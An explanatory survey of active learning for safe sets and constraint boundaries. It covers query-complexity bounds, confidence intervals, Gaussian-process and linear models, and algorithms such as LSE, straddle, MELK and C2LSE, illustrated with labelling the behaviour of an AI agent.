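# Active learning of safe sets and constraint boundaries with formal sample guarantees

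## What is a safe set, and what can be guaranteed about learning one?

Active learning of safe sets is a topic in machine learning and statistics that deals with problems where an unknown rule separates acceptable options from unacceptable ones, and checking each option is expensive, slow or risky. A learner (usually a program) uses the results so far to choose which option to check next. Most methods have it check options in the uncertain region between those that look safe and those that look unsafe. The methods come with theorems that, given certain assumptions about the unknown rule, put an upper limit on the number of checks the learner needs or the number of unsafe options it tries along the way. Researchers have applied such methods to algae in lakes, spinal-cord stimulation and the tuning of robots, and the same questions come up when people try to teach an AI system which behaviour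 is acceptable.

When the limits on an AI agent's behaviour can't be written as a formula, a common tool is a cost model, a separate neural network trained on human judgments to score how harmful each behaviour is. The usual method for language models comes from *Safe RLHF* (2023), which trains one network to score helpfulness and another to score harmfulness, then trains the language model to raise the first score while keeping the average of the second below a threshold. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) still starts from this method. One successor, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), replaces the limit on the average with a high-confidence guarantee. However, its cost model was trained on an existing dataset of labels, so there was no choice to make about which behaviours to show the labelers.

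In *TraCeS*, Low, Gong and Kumar (2025) trained simulated robots from accept-or-reject verdicts on whole runs. The robots' behaviour kept changing during training, so the researchers had to keep choosing new runs to label. They picked the runs whose predicted total cost was most uncertain relative to its mean. Across the eight tasks in their main comparison, the average number of labelled runs ranged from 2,749 to 5,830 per task, while a simpler estimator used 6,000 or 12,000. The selection rule is a heuristic. Low and colleagues prove a bound on an approximation inside their training objective, but they don't prove how many labels are enough.

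How much the number of labels matters depends on how long the labeler takes over each one. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026), a person took about 5.3 seconds to judge a driving trajectory. At that pace, one person could label 5,830 trajectories in under nine hours. If an expert instead had to spend an hour reading a log of an agent's work for each label, 5,830 labels would take about three working years.

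### The terms

An option $x$ may be a single reply, a whole run, a controller or a dose. The constraint function $g$ gives each option a number, and the option is safe when that number is at least the threshold $h$. The safe set is $\{x : g(x) \ge h\}$, and the boundary is where $g$ crosses $h$. The distance $|g(x) - h|$ is the option's gap.

The learner does not know $g$ and can learn about it only through queries. Each query checks one option, counts as one sample, and returns either a noisy value, $y = g(x) + \text{noise}$, or a yes/no label. A violation occurs when the learner queries or acts on an option that is actually unsafe. The certified safe set contains the options that the data so far show to be safe with high probability. Ideally, it grows towards the true safe set without ever including an unsafe option.

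Some papers use a cost $c(x)$ instead and count a behaviour as acceptable when $c(x)$ is at most some $\tau$, which is the same condition with $g = -c$ and $h = -\tau$. *Evaluating Gaussian Process Metamodels and Sequential Designs for Noisy Level Set Estimation* (2018) fixes the threshold at zero, which loses no generality because $h$ can be subtracted from $g$. Yes/no labels also fit if $g(x)$ is the probability that a labeler approves $x$ and $h = 1/2$. A behaviour that splits the labelers evenly then lies exactly on the boundary. Such splits are common, and the crowdworkers in *Safe RLHF* had an agreement rate of 66.53% on safety.

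### Where the tests happen, and what a theorem can promise

In some problems, testing an unsafe option harms nobody. *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2022) considers a car manufacturer that has to choose a controller using people's feedback on safety and comfort. The controllers drive in simulation, so only the final recommendation has to be safe. Labelling recorded behaviour causes no further harm either, because any harm has already happened. Unsafe examples are valuable in such problems. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), programs that stood in for human labellers labelled synthetic trajectories. The resulting model recognised every unsafe state in the test data, although the agent had visited none of them in training. The baseline methods could get labels for unsafe states only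 by visiting them. They rarely did, learned nothing about such states, and produced agents that crashed often once deployed.

In other problems, every test can cause real harm. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) considers a physician trying out stimulation patterns on a patient with a spinal-cord injury. A painful pattern hurts the patient however much the physician learns from it, so every query has to satisfy $g(x) \ge h$. The learner therefore needs a seed set of options known to be safe before learning starts; without one, it has no permissible first query. The company may well face both kinds of problem. Labelers who read transcripts from a sandbox can look at anything, provided nothing leaks out, but a trial of new behaviour on paying customers could harm them.

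Theorems in this field give up to three guarantees. The most familiar is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner's final classification is correct to accuracy $\varepsilon$, where $\delta$ is the allowed failure probability. The meaning of $\varepsilon$ varies. In the standard theory of classification, set out in Zhu's *Interactive Machine Learning* (2023), $\varepsilon$ is a share of the inputs, and the learner may misclassify at most that much more of them than the best available classifier does. In *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation* (2013), $\varepsilon$ is in the units of $g$, and every option must be classified correctly unless its gap is at most $\varepsilon$. The second version is much better for safety, because a classifier with a 1% error rate can make all its errors on unsafe behaviour, including behaviour that is very unsafe.

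A theorem may also give a sample complexity, which is the number of queries that are sufficient for a stated $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, or necessary if the result is a lower bound. It may also bound the violations, either at zero with probability $1-\delta$ or at some permitted total.

Each of these guarantees is easy to achieve alone. A learner can eventually get the right answer by querying everything many times, keep its query count low by stopping immediately, or avoid violations by never leaving its seed set, though it then learns nothing. The guarantees therefore matter in combination. When tests are harmless, correctness and a query bound are enough, and a limit on violations during learning would only hinder the learner. Live testing requires all three, and SafeOpt, the method of Sui and colleagues, has a single theorem that covers them jointly.

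### Seven queries or a hundred

The simplest example has one dimension. Suppose the company's agent handles refunds, and let $x$, between 0 and 1, be the largest share of an order that it may refund without asking. Values of $x$ are safe below a single cut-off $b$ and unsafe above it. The company wants to find an interval no wider than 0.01 that contains $b$, and we assume for now that every answer it gets is correct.

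A grid does this with 99 queries, at 0.01, 0.02 and so on. Bisection starts at 0.5. If 0.5 is safe, $b$ lies above it and the next query is 0.75; if not, the next is 0.25. Each answer halves the interval, so after seven queries its width is 1/128, or about 0.008. Tightening the target to 0.0001 requires seven more queries with bisection and a total of 9,999 with a grid. The number of queries grows like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for bisection and $1/\varepsilon$ for a grid. *Activized Learning* (2011) similarly shows that $\log_2(m) + 1$ well-chosen labels can replace $m$ labels that arrive at random.

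However, bisection is suitable only when violations do no harm. If $b$ is 0.005, all seven queries, from 0.5 down to 0.0078, are violations. A cautious learner could instead move up from zero in steps of 0.01 and stop at the first violation. This causes at most one violation but can take up to 99 queries.

The saving depends on several favourable features of the example, one of which is that $g$ crosses the threshold only once. Suppose instead that the only unsafe values lie in a band of width 0.01 somewhere in the middle. A query outside the band then doesn't show which side the band is on, so it rules out only about one cell of the grid, and the learner again needs about a hundred queries. *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (Dasgupta, 2005) proves that, for narrow intervals on a line, no strategy for choosing labels can beat the order of $1/\varepsilon$. Wide bands are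 easier because random queries hit a band of width $r$ after about $1/r$ tries, and bisection then finds both edges. A company would presumably most like to find narrow pockets of unsafe behaviour, but choosing queries cleverly barely helps with those unless something other than the labels indicates where they are.

The number of dimensions also matters. On a line the boundary is a point, but in $d$ dimensions it is a surface that the learner has to trace. Castro and Nowak, in *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, a 2007 draft, derived the best achievable error rates for boundaries of a given smoothness. For a boundary with no sharp jumps but little other regularity, and with labels that are clearly right more often than wrong, the number of queries needed for a classification error of $\varepsilon$ grows like $(1/\varepsilon)^{d-1}$ when the learner chooses them and like $(1/\varepsilon)^{d}$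 when it does not. Ignoring constants, a 1% error in ten dimensions takes $10^{18}$ queries instead of $10^{20}$, which is 99% fewer but still far too many to run. These are worst-case figures for a very broad class of boundaries, which is why the methods in this field assume much more structure.

The example also has no noise. If one answer in ten is wrong wherever the learner asks, repeating each query a few times fixes the problem, and Castro and Nowak treat this case as effectively equivalent to perfect labels. Noise does much more harm if the answers approach coin flips near the boundary. Suppose the share of labelers who approve an option falls steadily through 50%, by one percentage point for each 0.01 of $x$. An option at distance 0.01 from the cut-off then gets 51% or 49% approval, and telling either from 50% takes on the order of $1/0.01^2$, or 10,000, labels. Active learning still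 beats random sampling in this case, with an error that falls like $1/n$ after $n$ labels rather than $n^{-2/3}$, but the saving in labels is no longer exponential. Zhu concludes more generally that researchers typically see exponential gains only for fairly simple classes of rules and under favourable noise.

### Confidence intervals

When answers are noisy, the learner uses the data to compute a confidence interval $[\ell(x), u(x)]$ for each option $x$, which contains $g(x)$ with a stated probability. If the whole interval lies above the threshold $h$, the learner counts the option as safe, and if it lies below $h$, as unsafe. If the interval contains $h$, the option is undecided and worth querying again. As answers come in, the intervals shrink until only options near the boundary remain undecided.

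Options with small gaps need the most queries. A bar based on $n$ repeated answers shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving the gap quadruples the queries needed, and an option exactly on the boundary would never be resolved. *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation* therefore classifies an option even if its bar extends past the threshold by up to $\varepsilon$. In live testing, an option joins the certified safe set once the lower end of its bar reaches the threshold, $\ell(x) \ge h$.

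The stated probability has to cover all the bars together. A thousand separate 95% intervals would leave about fifty wrong, and a learner that rechecks its intervals after every answer gives chance many more openings. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, accordingly require

$$\mathbb{P}\big[\ell_t(x) \le g(x) \le u_t(x)\ \text{ for all } x \text{ and all } t \ge 1\big] \ge 1-\delta,$$

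where $t$ counts the queries so far.

### Two models of the constraint

An answer about one option can reduce the learner's uncertainty about another only if the learner assumes some relation between them. Nearly all the theory relies on one of two such assumptions.

In the linear model a vector of $d$ features describes each option, and $g(x) = \theta^\top x$ for some unknown weights $\theta$. This is the usual setting of linear bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, or arms, and sees a noisy result for that arm only. After queries $x_1, \dots, x_t$ the learner estimates $\theta$ by least squares and forms the design matrix $A_t = \sum_i x_i x_i^\top$, a record of which directions in feature space it has tested and how often. The interval is

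$$\hat\theta^\top x \pm \beta_t \sqrt{x^\top A_t^{-1} x},$$

with a multiplier $\beta_t$ that grows as $\delta$ shrinks. Take two features, money spent and files deleted. A hundred queries of the option $(1,0)$ bring the square root down to 0.1 for spending and leave it unbounded for deletion. Another 25 queries of $(0,1)$ bring it to 0.2 for deletion, and the option $(1,1)$, which nobody has tested, now has an interval too, with a square root of about 0.22. Lindner and colleagues point out a price for letting earlier answers steer later queries: the standard intervals that remain valid in that case are wider by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$.

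The Gaussian process (GP) model drops the straight-line assumption. A GP gives each input a predicted value and an uncertainty, using similarity to inputs already tested. A kernel $k(x,x')$ states how similar two inputs are, and so how far a measurement generalises. After $t$ noisy answers $\mathbf{y}_t$ the posterior mean and variance are

$$\mu_t(x) = \mathbf{k}_t(x)^\top(\mathbf{K}_t + \lambda \mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{y}_t, \qquad \sigma_t^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}_t(x)^\top(\mathbf{K}_t + \lambda \mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{k}_t(x).$$

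Here $\mathbf{k}_t(x)$ lists the similarities between $x$ and the tested inputs, $\mathbf{K}_t$ contains the similarities among the tested inputs, and $\lambda$ is the noise variance. Suppose $k(x,x)=1$, $\lambda = 0.1$, and the learner has tested one input and measured 2. At an input with similarity 0.9 to the tested one, the prediction is about 1.6 and the variance falls from 1 to 0.26. At an input with similarity 0.1, the prediction is about 0.2 and the variance falls only to 0.99. The variance formula does not include the measured values $\mathbf{y}_t$, so with a fixed kernel, a surprising measurement changes the prediction but not the variance.

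The interval is $\mu_t(x) \pm \beta_t\,\sigma_t(x)$, and different proofs justify it with different assumptions. The query bound in *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation* assumes that $g$ is a random draw from the GP. Sui and colleagues instead treat $g$ as fixed and assume a bound $B$ on its norm in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the space of functions that belongs to the kernel. This norm measures how rough a function is relative to the kernel. For two inputs with similarity 0.9, a function that equals $+1$ at both can have a squared norm as low as 1.05, while one that changes from $+1$ to $-1$ needs at least 20. Bounding the norm therefore limits how abruptly $g$ can change from safe to unsafe between similar inputs.

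Information gain, written $\gamma_t$, is the most that $t$ queries can reveal about $g$ under the model. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, brought it into the analysis of these methods, and it sets the length of most GP guarantees. Near-duplicate queries reveal little, so a smooth kernel keeps $\gamma_t$ small. For the popular squared-exponential kernel, in which similarity falls off with distance along a bell curve, it grows no faster than the order of $(\log t)^{d+1}$. Both quantities enter the multiplier that Fiedler and colleagues describe as the most common in analyses of SafeOpt and its relatives, a 2017 result of Chowdhury and Gopalan:

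$$\beta_t = B + R\sqrt{2\,(\gamma_{t-1} + 1 + \log(1/\delta))},$$

where $R$ measures the size of the noise. A rougher constraint, a richer model or a stricter $\delta$ all widen the intervals.

Some proofs also use a Lipschitz constant $L$, the most $g$ can change per unit of distance. If tests show that $g$ exceeds $h$ by at least 0.2 at a refund limit of 0.30, and $L = 2$, then every limit from 0.30 to 0.40 must also be safe, so those limits need no further tests.

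All of this assumes that the model can represent the true constraint. The misspecification error $\zeta$ is the largest difference between $g$ and the best function the model can represent. It does not shrink with more data, so an option whose gap is smaller than $\zeta$ may stay misclassified however many labels the company buys.

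## How many queries does it take to map a boundary when unsafe points may be tested?

In level-set estimation, a learner has to sort every option into those with $g(x) \ge h$ and those with $g(x) < h$. It may query any option, including unsafe ones, as a company can when it tests its agent in a sandbox. The number of queries needed depends mainly on how small the gaps $|g(x) - h|$ are, and also on how well the result for one option generalises to others.

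### The price of a small gap

Suppose first that answers don't generalise at all. The company has 100 unrelated items to sort, each query returns $g(x)$ plus Gaussian noise with variance 1, and all 100 verdicts should be right with probability 95%. After $n$ queries of one item, the average answer misses $g(x)$ by more than $w$ with probability at most $2e^{-nw^2/2}$. If each of the $K$ items may fail with probability $\delta/K$, the chance that any of them fails is at most $\delta$. Solving for $w$ gives an error of at most $\sqrt{2\ln(2K/\delta)/n}$, and the average falls on the correct side of the threshold once this error is smaller than the gap. That takes

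$$n = \frac{2\ln(2K/\delta)}{\text{gap}^2}$$

queries of the item. With $K = 100$ and $\delta = 0.05$ the numerator is about 16.6, so an item with a gap of 0.1 needs about 1,660 queries and an item with a gap of 0.01 needs about 166,000. The number of items matters much less, since 10,000 items instead of 100 would raise the numerator only to 25.8. Yes/no labels have a variance of at most 1/4, which divides the counts by four. Even so, an item that 60% of labelers approve needs about 415 labels.

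If 99 of the items have a gap of 0.1 and one has a gap of 0.01, the total is about 330,000 queries, and half of them go to that one item. A learner that gave every item as many queries as the hardest one needs would use 16.6 million. Choosing queries adaptively helps mostly by avoiding this waste.

Without the tolerance $\varepsilon$, the learner would never classify an item exactly on the threshold. It also couldn't recognise such an item and give up, because it can't distinguish a gap of zero from a gap slightly too small to detect with the data so far. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, no item needs more than about 6,600 queries. The learner may then accept an item unsafe by up to $\varepsilon$, but the company can prevent this by running the whole procedure against the stricter threshold $h + \varepsilon$. Everything the learner accepts is then safe, but it may reject some safe items with values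 up to $h + 2\varepsilon$.

Often the number of labels is fixed in advance, and the failure probability depends on it. Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier studied this version in 2016 as the thresholding bandit problem. For unrelated items with unit noise, an item with $n$ queries ends up on the wrong side with probability at most $e^{-n\,\text{gap}^2/2}$. It is therefore best to split a budget of $T$ queries roughly in proportion to $1/\text{gap}^2$. The chance of any error is then at most $K e^{-T/(2H)}$, where $H$ is the sum of $1/\text{gap}^2$ over all items. In the example $H$ is 19,900. A budget of 330,000 gives a bound of about 2.5%, but with half that budget the bound exceeds 1 and is useless. If the learner divided the 330,000 equally, it would misclassify the hard item about 28% of the time. $H$ determines the difficulty in both versions, but a learner with a fixed budget can't promise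 a failure probability beforehand because it doesn't know $H$.

### Choosing queries with a Gaussian process

Real options usually resemble one another, and a GP lets the learner use that resemblance to choose the next query. *Active Learning For Identifying Function Threshold Boundaries* (Bryan, Schneider and colleagues, 2005) compared several rules for making this choice. A learner that always queries the option whose classification is most doubtful keeps querying around the first point it finds near the boundary and never explores the rest. Querying where the variance is largest spreads the queries evenly, which wastes some of them on regions far from the threshold.

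Their straddle heuristic combines the two considerations in one score:

$$\text{straddle}(x) = 1.96\,\sigma(x) - |\mu(x) - h|.$$

Suppose one option is predicted to lie exactly on the threshold, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and another is predicted to lie 0.3 above it, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The first has a 50% chance of being unsafe and the second only 23%, so a rule that considers only how uncertain it is whether an option is safe picks the first. Straddle scores them 0.10 and 0.48 and picks the second, because its value is much less certain.

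On a two-dimensional wave-shaped function, straddle needed 106 queries on average to classify 99% of test points correctly, compared with 207 for the variance rule and 617 for random choice. The rule based on doubt alone had not reached 99% after 10,000 queries. In four dimensions, with a target of 95%, the averages were 1,265 for straddle, 2,320 for variance and 6,254 for random choice. Straddle therefore needed about a fifth to a sixth as many queries as random choice, and about half as many as the variance rule, which ignores the threshold. Rules that multiply doubt by uncertainty did about as well as straddle, and one of them needed fewer queries on a discontinuous test function (740 against 963). Bryan and colleagues had no theorem for any of these rules.

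The LSE algorithm (for Level Set Estimation), from *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation*, supplied one in 2013. For each option it keeps a region $C_t(x)$, the intersection of all the confidence intervals computed so far, so the region can only shrink. With $\ell_t(x)$ and $u_t(x)$ as the region's lower and upper ends, the classification rule is:

- above the threshold if $\ell_t(x) + \varepsilon > h$,
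- below the threshold if $u_t(x) - \varepsilon \le h$,
- undecided otherwise.

A verdict, once given, is final. The next query goes to the undecided option with the largest ambiguity,

$$a_t(x) = \min\{u_t(x) - h,\; h - \ell_t(x)\},$$

which is how far the region extends past the threshold on its shorter side. If the learner uses only the latest interval $\mu \pm \beta\sigma$ instead of the intersection, the ambiguity equals $\beta\sigma(x) - |\mu(x) - h|$. With $\beta = 1.96$ that is exactly the straddle score, so the 2013 analysis also explains why the older heuristic works.

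The proof has a simple core. An option can stay undecided only while its ambiguity is at least $\varepsilon$, so the algorithm finishes once the largest ambiguity drops below $\varepsilon$. The ambiguity of a queried option is at most $\beta_t$ times its standard deviation. The ambiguities of successive queries never increase, so the last one is no larger than the average. Finally, the variances at the queried options, each taken just before its query, add up to at most a constant times the information gain $\gamma_T$. Together these steps show that LSE finishes after at most about

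$$T \approx \frac{2}{\ln(1 + 1/\lambda)} \cdot \frac{\beta_T^2\,\gamma_T}{\varepsilon^2}$$

queries, where $\lambda$ is the noise variance, and that with probability at least $1-\delta$ every option with a gap above $\varepsilon$ is then on the correct side. For the squared-exponential kernel the condition becomes $T/(\log T)^{d+2} \ge C/\varepsilon^2$, so the price of accuracy is again roughly $1/\varepsilon^2$, and the dimension $d$ enters through the exponent of the logarithm.

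In experiments on chlorophyll levels in Lake Zurich and on response times of 1,568 internet servers, LSE and straddle performed about equally, and both clearly beat the variance rule. But LSE used a fixed multiplier of 3, while the theorem requires about 6.6 for the lake's 10,000 grid points, $\delta = 0.05$ and 100 queries. The query count grows with the square of the multiplier, so the theorem's value would require roughly five times as many queries. The experiments therefore support LSE's way of choosing queries more than they support its guarantee.

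Two later algorithms use a different score to choose queries. *Truncated Variance Reduction* (Bogunovic, Scarlett and colleagues, 2016) chooses the query that most reduces the total uncertainty of all undecided options, which takes into account what a query reveals about its neighbours. Its bound on the number of queries has the same general form as LSE's. RMILE (Zanette, Zhang and Kochenderfer, 2018) instead maximises the expected volume that the model can identify as above the threshold. It has only asymptotic guarantees, which describe its behaviour as the number of queries grows without limit and can't be used to work out how many labels to buy.

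All these counts assume that every query takes the same effort and that each waits for the previous answer. Labelers usually work in parallel, and LSE can accommodate them because a GP's variances don't depend on the answers. It can plan 30 queries at once by updating the variances as if the answers had come in. On the test data, this reduced accuracy only slightly. It also shortened the boat's route on the lake, where one-at-a-time queries required more than six times the travel. Kearns, Jedynak and Lipor (2023), in *A Finite-Horizon Approach to Active Level Set Estimation*, account for travel distance when choosing queries. Bisection takes few queries, but the sensor crosses half the remaining interval each time. If it moves only a quarter of the way in, their formulas imply that it needs ten queries instead of seven to bring the average interval below 1% of the range, but travels a third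 less in total.

### What the gaps imply in a linear model

The LSE bound depends on $\varepsilon$ and the model, but not on how far the options' values are from the threshold. If most are far from it, the learner should finish much sooner, and a good theorem would account for that. Such a result is easiest to get for the linear model $g(x) = \theta^\top x$. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Level Set Estimation* (Mason, Camilleri and colleagues, 2021) starts with this model.

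Suppose the learner fixes its list of $n$ queries before it sees any answers and gives option $x$ a share $p_x$ of them. Write $A(p) = \sum_x p_x\, x x^\top$, so that the design matrix is $nA(p)$. With unit noise, the least-squares estimate $\hat\theta$ satisfies, for all $K$ options at once and with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|x^\top(\hat\theta - \theta)| \le \sqrt{x^\top A(p)^{-1} x}\;\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2K/\delta)}{n}}.$$

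The second factor is the error bound for unrelated items. The first measures how poorly the chosen queries cover the direction $x$. Every verdict is right if each option's error is smaller than its gap, and rearranging that condition gives

$$n > 2\ln(2K/\delta)\;\max_x \frac{x^\top A(p)^{-1}x}{(\theta^\top x - h)^2}.$$

The learner controls $p$, so the best it can do is to minimise the right-hand side:

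$$\rho^* = \min_p \max_x \frac{x^\top A(p)^{-1}x}{(\theta^\top x - h)^2}.$$

The complexity of the problem is the largest ratio of uncertainty to squared gap, under the design that minimizes this maximum. For unrelated items, it reduces to the sum $H$.

Shared features can greatly reduce the number of queries. A classical result in experimental design is that, with $d$ features, some design keeps $x^\top A(p)^{-1}x$ at or below $d$ for every item. If all 100 items have a gap of 0.1 and five features describe them fully, about 8,300 queries are enough, compared with 166,000 if the items are unrelated. Features help less when one item is very hard. If one of the 100 has a gap of 0.01, the same reasoning guarantees only that about 174,000 queries are enough, nearly all of them for the hard item.

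The most informative queries are not always near the boundary. In one benchmark that Mason and colleagues use, the most informative option is far below the threshold, because querying it gives a precise estimate of a weight that affects the classification of many other options. LSE queries only unclassified options, so it stops querying such an option once it has classified it.

No algorithm can do much better than $\rho^*$. Mason and colleagues prove that, with unit Gaussian noise, any algorithm that returns the correct set with probability at least $1-\delta$, whatever $\theta$ is, needs an average of at least

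$$2\rho^* \ln\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta}$$

queries. The reason is that the learner has to rule out every alternative $\theta'$ under which some option would change sides. The hardest alternative to rule out is one that moves the option with the largest ratio just across the threshold. For the 100 unrelated items with one hard case, the lower bound is about 84,000 queries and the design above uses 330,000. The difference comes from the logarithms, since the upper bound pays for 100 separate verdicts and the lower bound doesn't.

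### MELK, round by round

The ideal design depends on the gaps, which the learner doesn't know. MELK, the algorithm of Mason and colleagues, approximates it in rounds. (The name stands for Misspecified Explicit Level set via Kernelization, and it also handles kernels and models that are slightly wrong.) All options start in an active set. In round $t$ the tolerance is $2^{-t}$, and MELK does the following:

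1. It computes the design that minimises the largest $x^\top A(p)^{-1}x$ among the active options. The queries themselves may go to any option, including one it has already classified.
2. It draws enough queries from this design to bring the error for every active option below $2^{-t}$. Since the tolerance halves each time, the number of queries quadruples from round to round if the active set stays the same.
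3. It estimates $\theta$ from this round's answers alone. Because the design was fixed before those answers arrived, the narrow intervals for non-adaptive queries remain valid.
4. It declares an option safe if its estimate exceeds $h + 2\cdot 2^{-t}$ and unsafe if its estimate is below $h - 2\cdot 2^{-t}$. These options leave the active set, and the rest go on to the next round.

MELK stops when the active set is empty or the tolerance is well below $\varepsilon$. In the example with unrelated items, the 99 items with a gap of 0.1 leave the active set in round five, when the cut-off is 0.0625 from the threshold. The hard item stays until round eight or nine, so MELK samples only that item after round five.

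Each round costs at most a constant times $\rho^*$. An option with a large gap leaves early, so any option still active in round $t$ has a gap below $6\cdot 2^{-t}$, and paying for a tolerance of $2^{-t}$ is therefore never much more than the option's own gap requires. The number of rounds is about $\log_2(1/\text{smallest gap})$. If the linear model is exactly right, the total is, up to constants and very slowly growing terms,

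$$(M^2 + \lambda)\;\rho^*\;\log\frac{1}{\text{smallest gap}}\;\log\frac{K}{\delta},$$

where $M$ is a bound on $|g|$. (If the model is off by $\zeta$, MELK can't resolve gaps below a certain size at all.)

"Nearly optimal" means that this upper bound and the lower bound both contain $\rho^*$, so they scale the same way with the problem's gaps. The upper bound has extra factors for the number of options, the number of rounds and the size of $g$. Earlier bounds, including LSE's, scale like $\gamma_T/(\text{smallest gap})^2$, as if every option were as hard as the hardest one. MELK's bound is never worse than that, up to logarithms, and is much better when most gaps are large.

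The constants are large. With $M = 1$, the query numbers in the published algorithm add up to about 116 million for the example of 100 items, about 350 times what the ideal design needs. Querying every item 166,000 times, as the hardest one requires, would take only 16.6 million queries, although the learner would have to know the smallest gap. The theorem is good evidence of how the number of queries grows as gaps shrink, but a poor basis for a labelling budget. In their main GP experiments, Mason and colleagues replaced the proven intervals with the usual multiplier of 3 because they found the theoretical values overly conservative. In a noisy test with 200 candidate points, MELK then performed very similarly to the method of Bogunovic and colleagues, which has the weaker theorem.

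By default, MELK returns every option it hasn't declared unsafe, including undecided ones. A company that wants a safe set can use an alternative from Mason and colleagues that returns only the options declared safe. If the model is right, that set contains no unsafe option with probability at least $1-\delta$, and it misses only safe options whose gaps are within the tolerance.

### Continuous options and stopping rules

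LSE and MELK both work through a finite list of options. If an option is a setting on a continuous dial, the learner has to impose a grid, and a coarse grid loses accuracy while a fine one is slow to compute. Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee*, avoid the grid with an algorithm called C2LSE. It queries the point that maximises

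$$\frac{\sigma(x)}{\max(\varepsilon,\,|\mu(x) - h|)}.$$

Without the $\varepsilon$, a point predicted to lie almost exactly on the threshold would have an enormous score no matter how often the learner had queried it, and the search would get stuck there, as it does with the doubt-based rule of 2005.

Their theorem requires $T/\gamma_T \ge 2\beta^2/(\varepsilon^2\ln(1+1/\lambda))$, along with a technical condition on the scores. Every point is then either classified correctly or marked undecided with a gap of at most $2\varepsilon$, with probability at least $2\Phi(\beta) - 1$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. With $\beta = 1.96$, noise variance $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the number of queries $T$ must be at least about 320 times the information gain $\gamma_T$.

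This is the same expression as LSE's bound, except that $\beta$ is a constant. It can be constant because the probability, about 95% at $\beta = 1.96$, applies to each point separately. Covering 1,000 options jointly would require $\beta \approx 4.06$ and more than four times as many queries per unit of information gain. C2LSE removes the grid, but its guarantee is weaker than LSE's because it doesn't cover all points jointly, which is what matters most for safety.

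Ngo and colleagues tested C2LSE on three synthetic functions, two car-design problems and one problem closer to AI testing, which was to find the combinations of scaling, rotation and shear that keep a digit-recognition network's error rate below 4%. C2LSE had better classification scores on all six problems than straddle, LSE, RMILE and the method of Bogunovic and colleagues. Its lead was largest on the two functions whose target region is split into many small pieces covering under 8% of the space, and slight on a car-design problem where the region covers about a third. Some of the lead may come from tuning, because the researchers chose $\varepsilon$ from five values but ran the other methods with their recommended settings. Their tests show that $\varepsilon$ strongly affects where C2LSE samples.

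In practice the learner also has to know when to stop. The natural rule is to stop once every option has a verdict, but with noisy answers and options near the threshold this may never happen. Ishibashi, Matsui and colleagues (2025), in *An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion*, let the model decide. For each option they compute three probabilities under the GP: that $g(x)$ is above $h$, that it is below $h$, and that its gap is larger than $\varepsilon$. Call the smallest of the three $r(x)$. It is small if the option is clearly on one side, and also if it is clearly too close to the threshold to be worth more queries. The learner queries the option with the largest $r(x)$ and stops when

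$$\sum_x r(x) \le \delta.$$

Each option then gets the most probable of three labels: above, below or within the margin. The theorem shows that all the labels are correct together with probability at least $1 - \sum_x r(x)$, so the rule provides the joint guarantee that C2LSE lacks. It doesn't bound the number of queries needed for the sum to get that small.

Few users could name a sensible $\varepsilon$, so Ishibashi and colleagues derive it from a number $m$, roughly the number of repeat measurements to allow for an option too close to the threshold to classify. Their main experiments use $m = 5$, 400 candidate points and $\delta = 0.01$. If the noise variance is a tenth of the model's prior variance, the margin is about 0.59 prior standard deviations on either side of the threshold. If the prior mean is at the threshold, about 44% of the options are expected to lie inside this margin before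 any queries. The guarantee can therefore hold while the learner leaves much of the map undecided, and a finer map requires a larger $m$ and more queries.

Ishibashi and colleagues compared their rule for choosing queries with straddle, RMILE, MELK and plain variance sampling. They used three standard noisy functions and two silicon ingots, where the task was to find regions too contaminated for solar cells among 19,481 measured points. On the three functions, no rule was clearly better than variance sampling, a much less favourable result for boundary-seeking rules than those of 2005 and 2013. On the ingots, MELK ended with lower scores than the others because it never revises a classification.

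The stopping rules differed more. Waiting for a complete classification often used up the whole budget. An older rule, which stops when simulated classification scores reach a target of 0.95, sometimes stopped while accuracy was still improving, and the actual score was then often below 0.95. The new rule stopped at about the time accuracy levelled off, and Ishibashi and colleagues describe it as conservative. However, the model computes the probabilities this rule uses, and in the experiments the learner re-estimated the kernel's settings from the same data after every query. If those settings are wrong, the sum of the probabilities can fall below $\delta$ while the true chance of an error is much higher.

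## Can a learner find the best allowed option without mapping the whole boundary?

Level-set estimation determines whether each option is acceptable, but a company usually deploys only one. Suppose it has 100 candidate configurations of its agent and wants the fastest acceptable one. Measuring each configuration's speed costs almost nothing, but checking whether its behaviour is acceptable requires paid labels. The company doesn't care which of the slower configurations are also acceptable.

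Lindner and colleagues turned this into a formal problem, constrained linear best-arm identification. The constraint follows the linear model $g(x) = \theta^\top x$, and each option also has a known reward $f(x)$, which is linear in the same features. The learner may query any option, safe or unsafe. With probability at least $1-\delta$ it must then recommend

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x:\,g(x)\ge h} f(x).$$

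### Which options matter

In the previous section's example of 100 unrelated items, 99 have a gap of 0.1 and one has a gap of 0.01. If the nine items with the highest rewards are unsafe and the tenth is safe, the learner only needs to check those ten, because the other 90 have lower rewards. If the item with the 0.01 gap is among those 90, the sum of $1/\text{gap}^2$ is 1,000 for the ten items, compared with 19,900 for the full map. At the earlier rate of 16.6 queries per unit, that is about 16,600 queries instead of 330,000. The learner doesn't need to know in advance which ten to check, because it can test items in descending order of reward until it finds a safe one.

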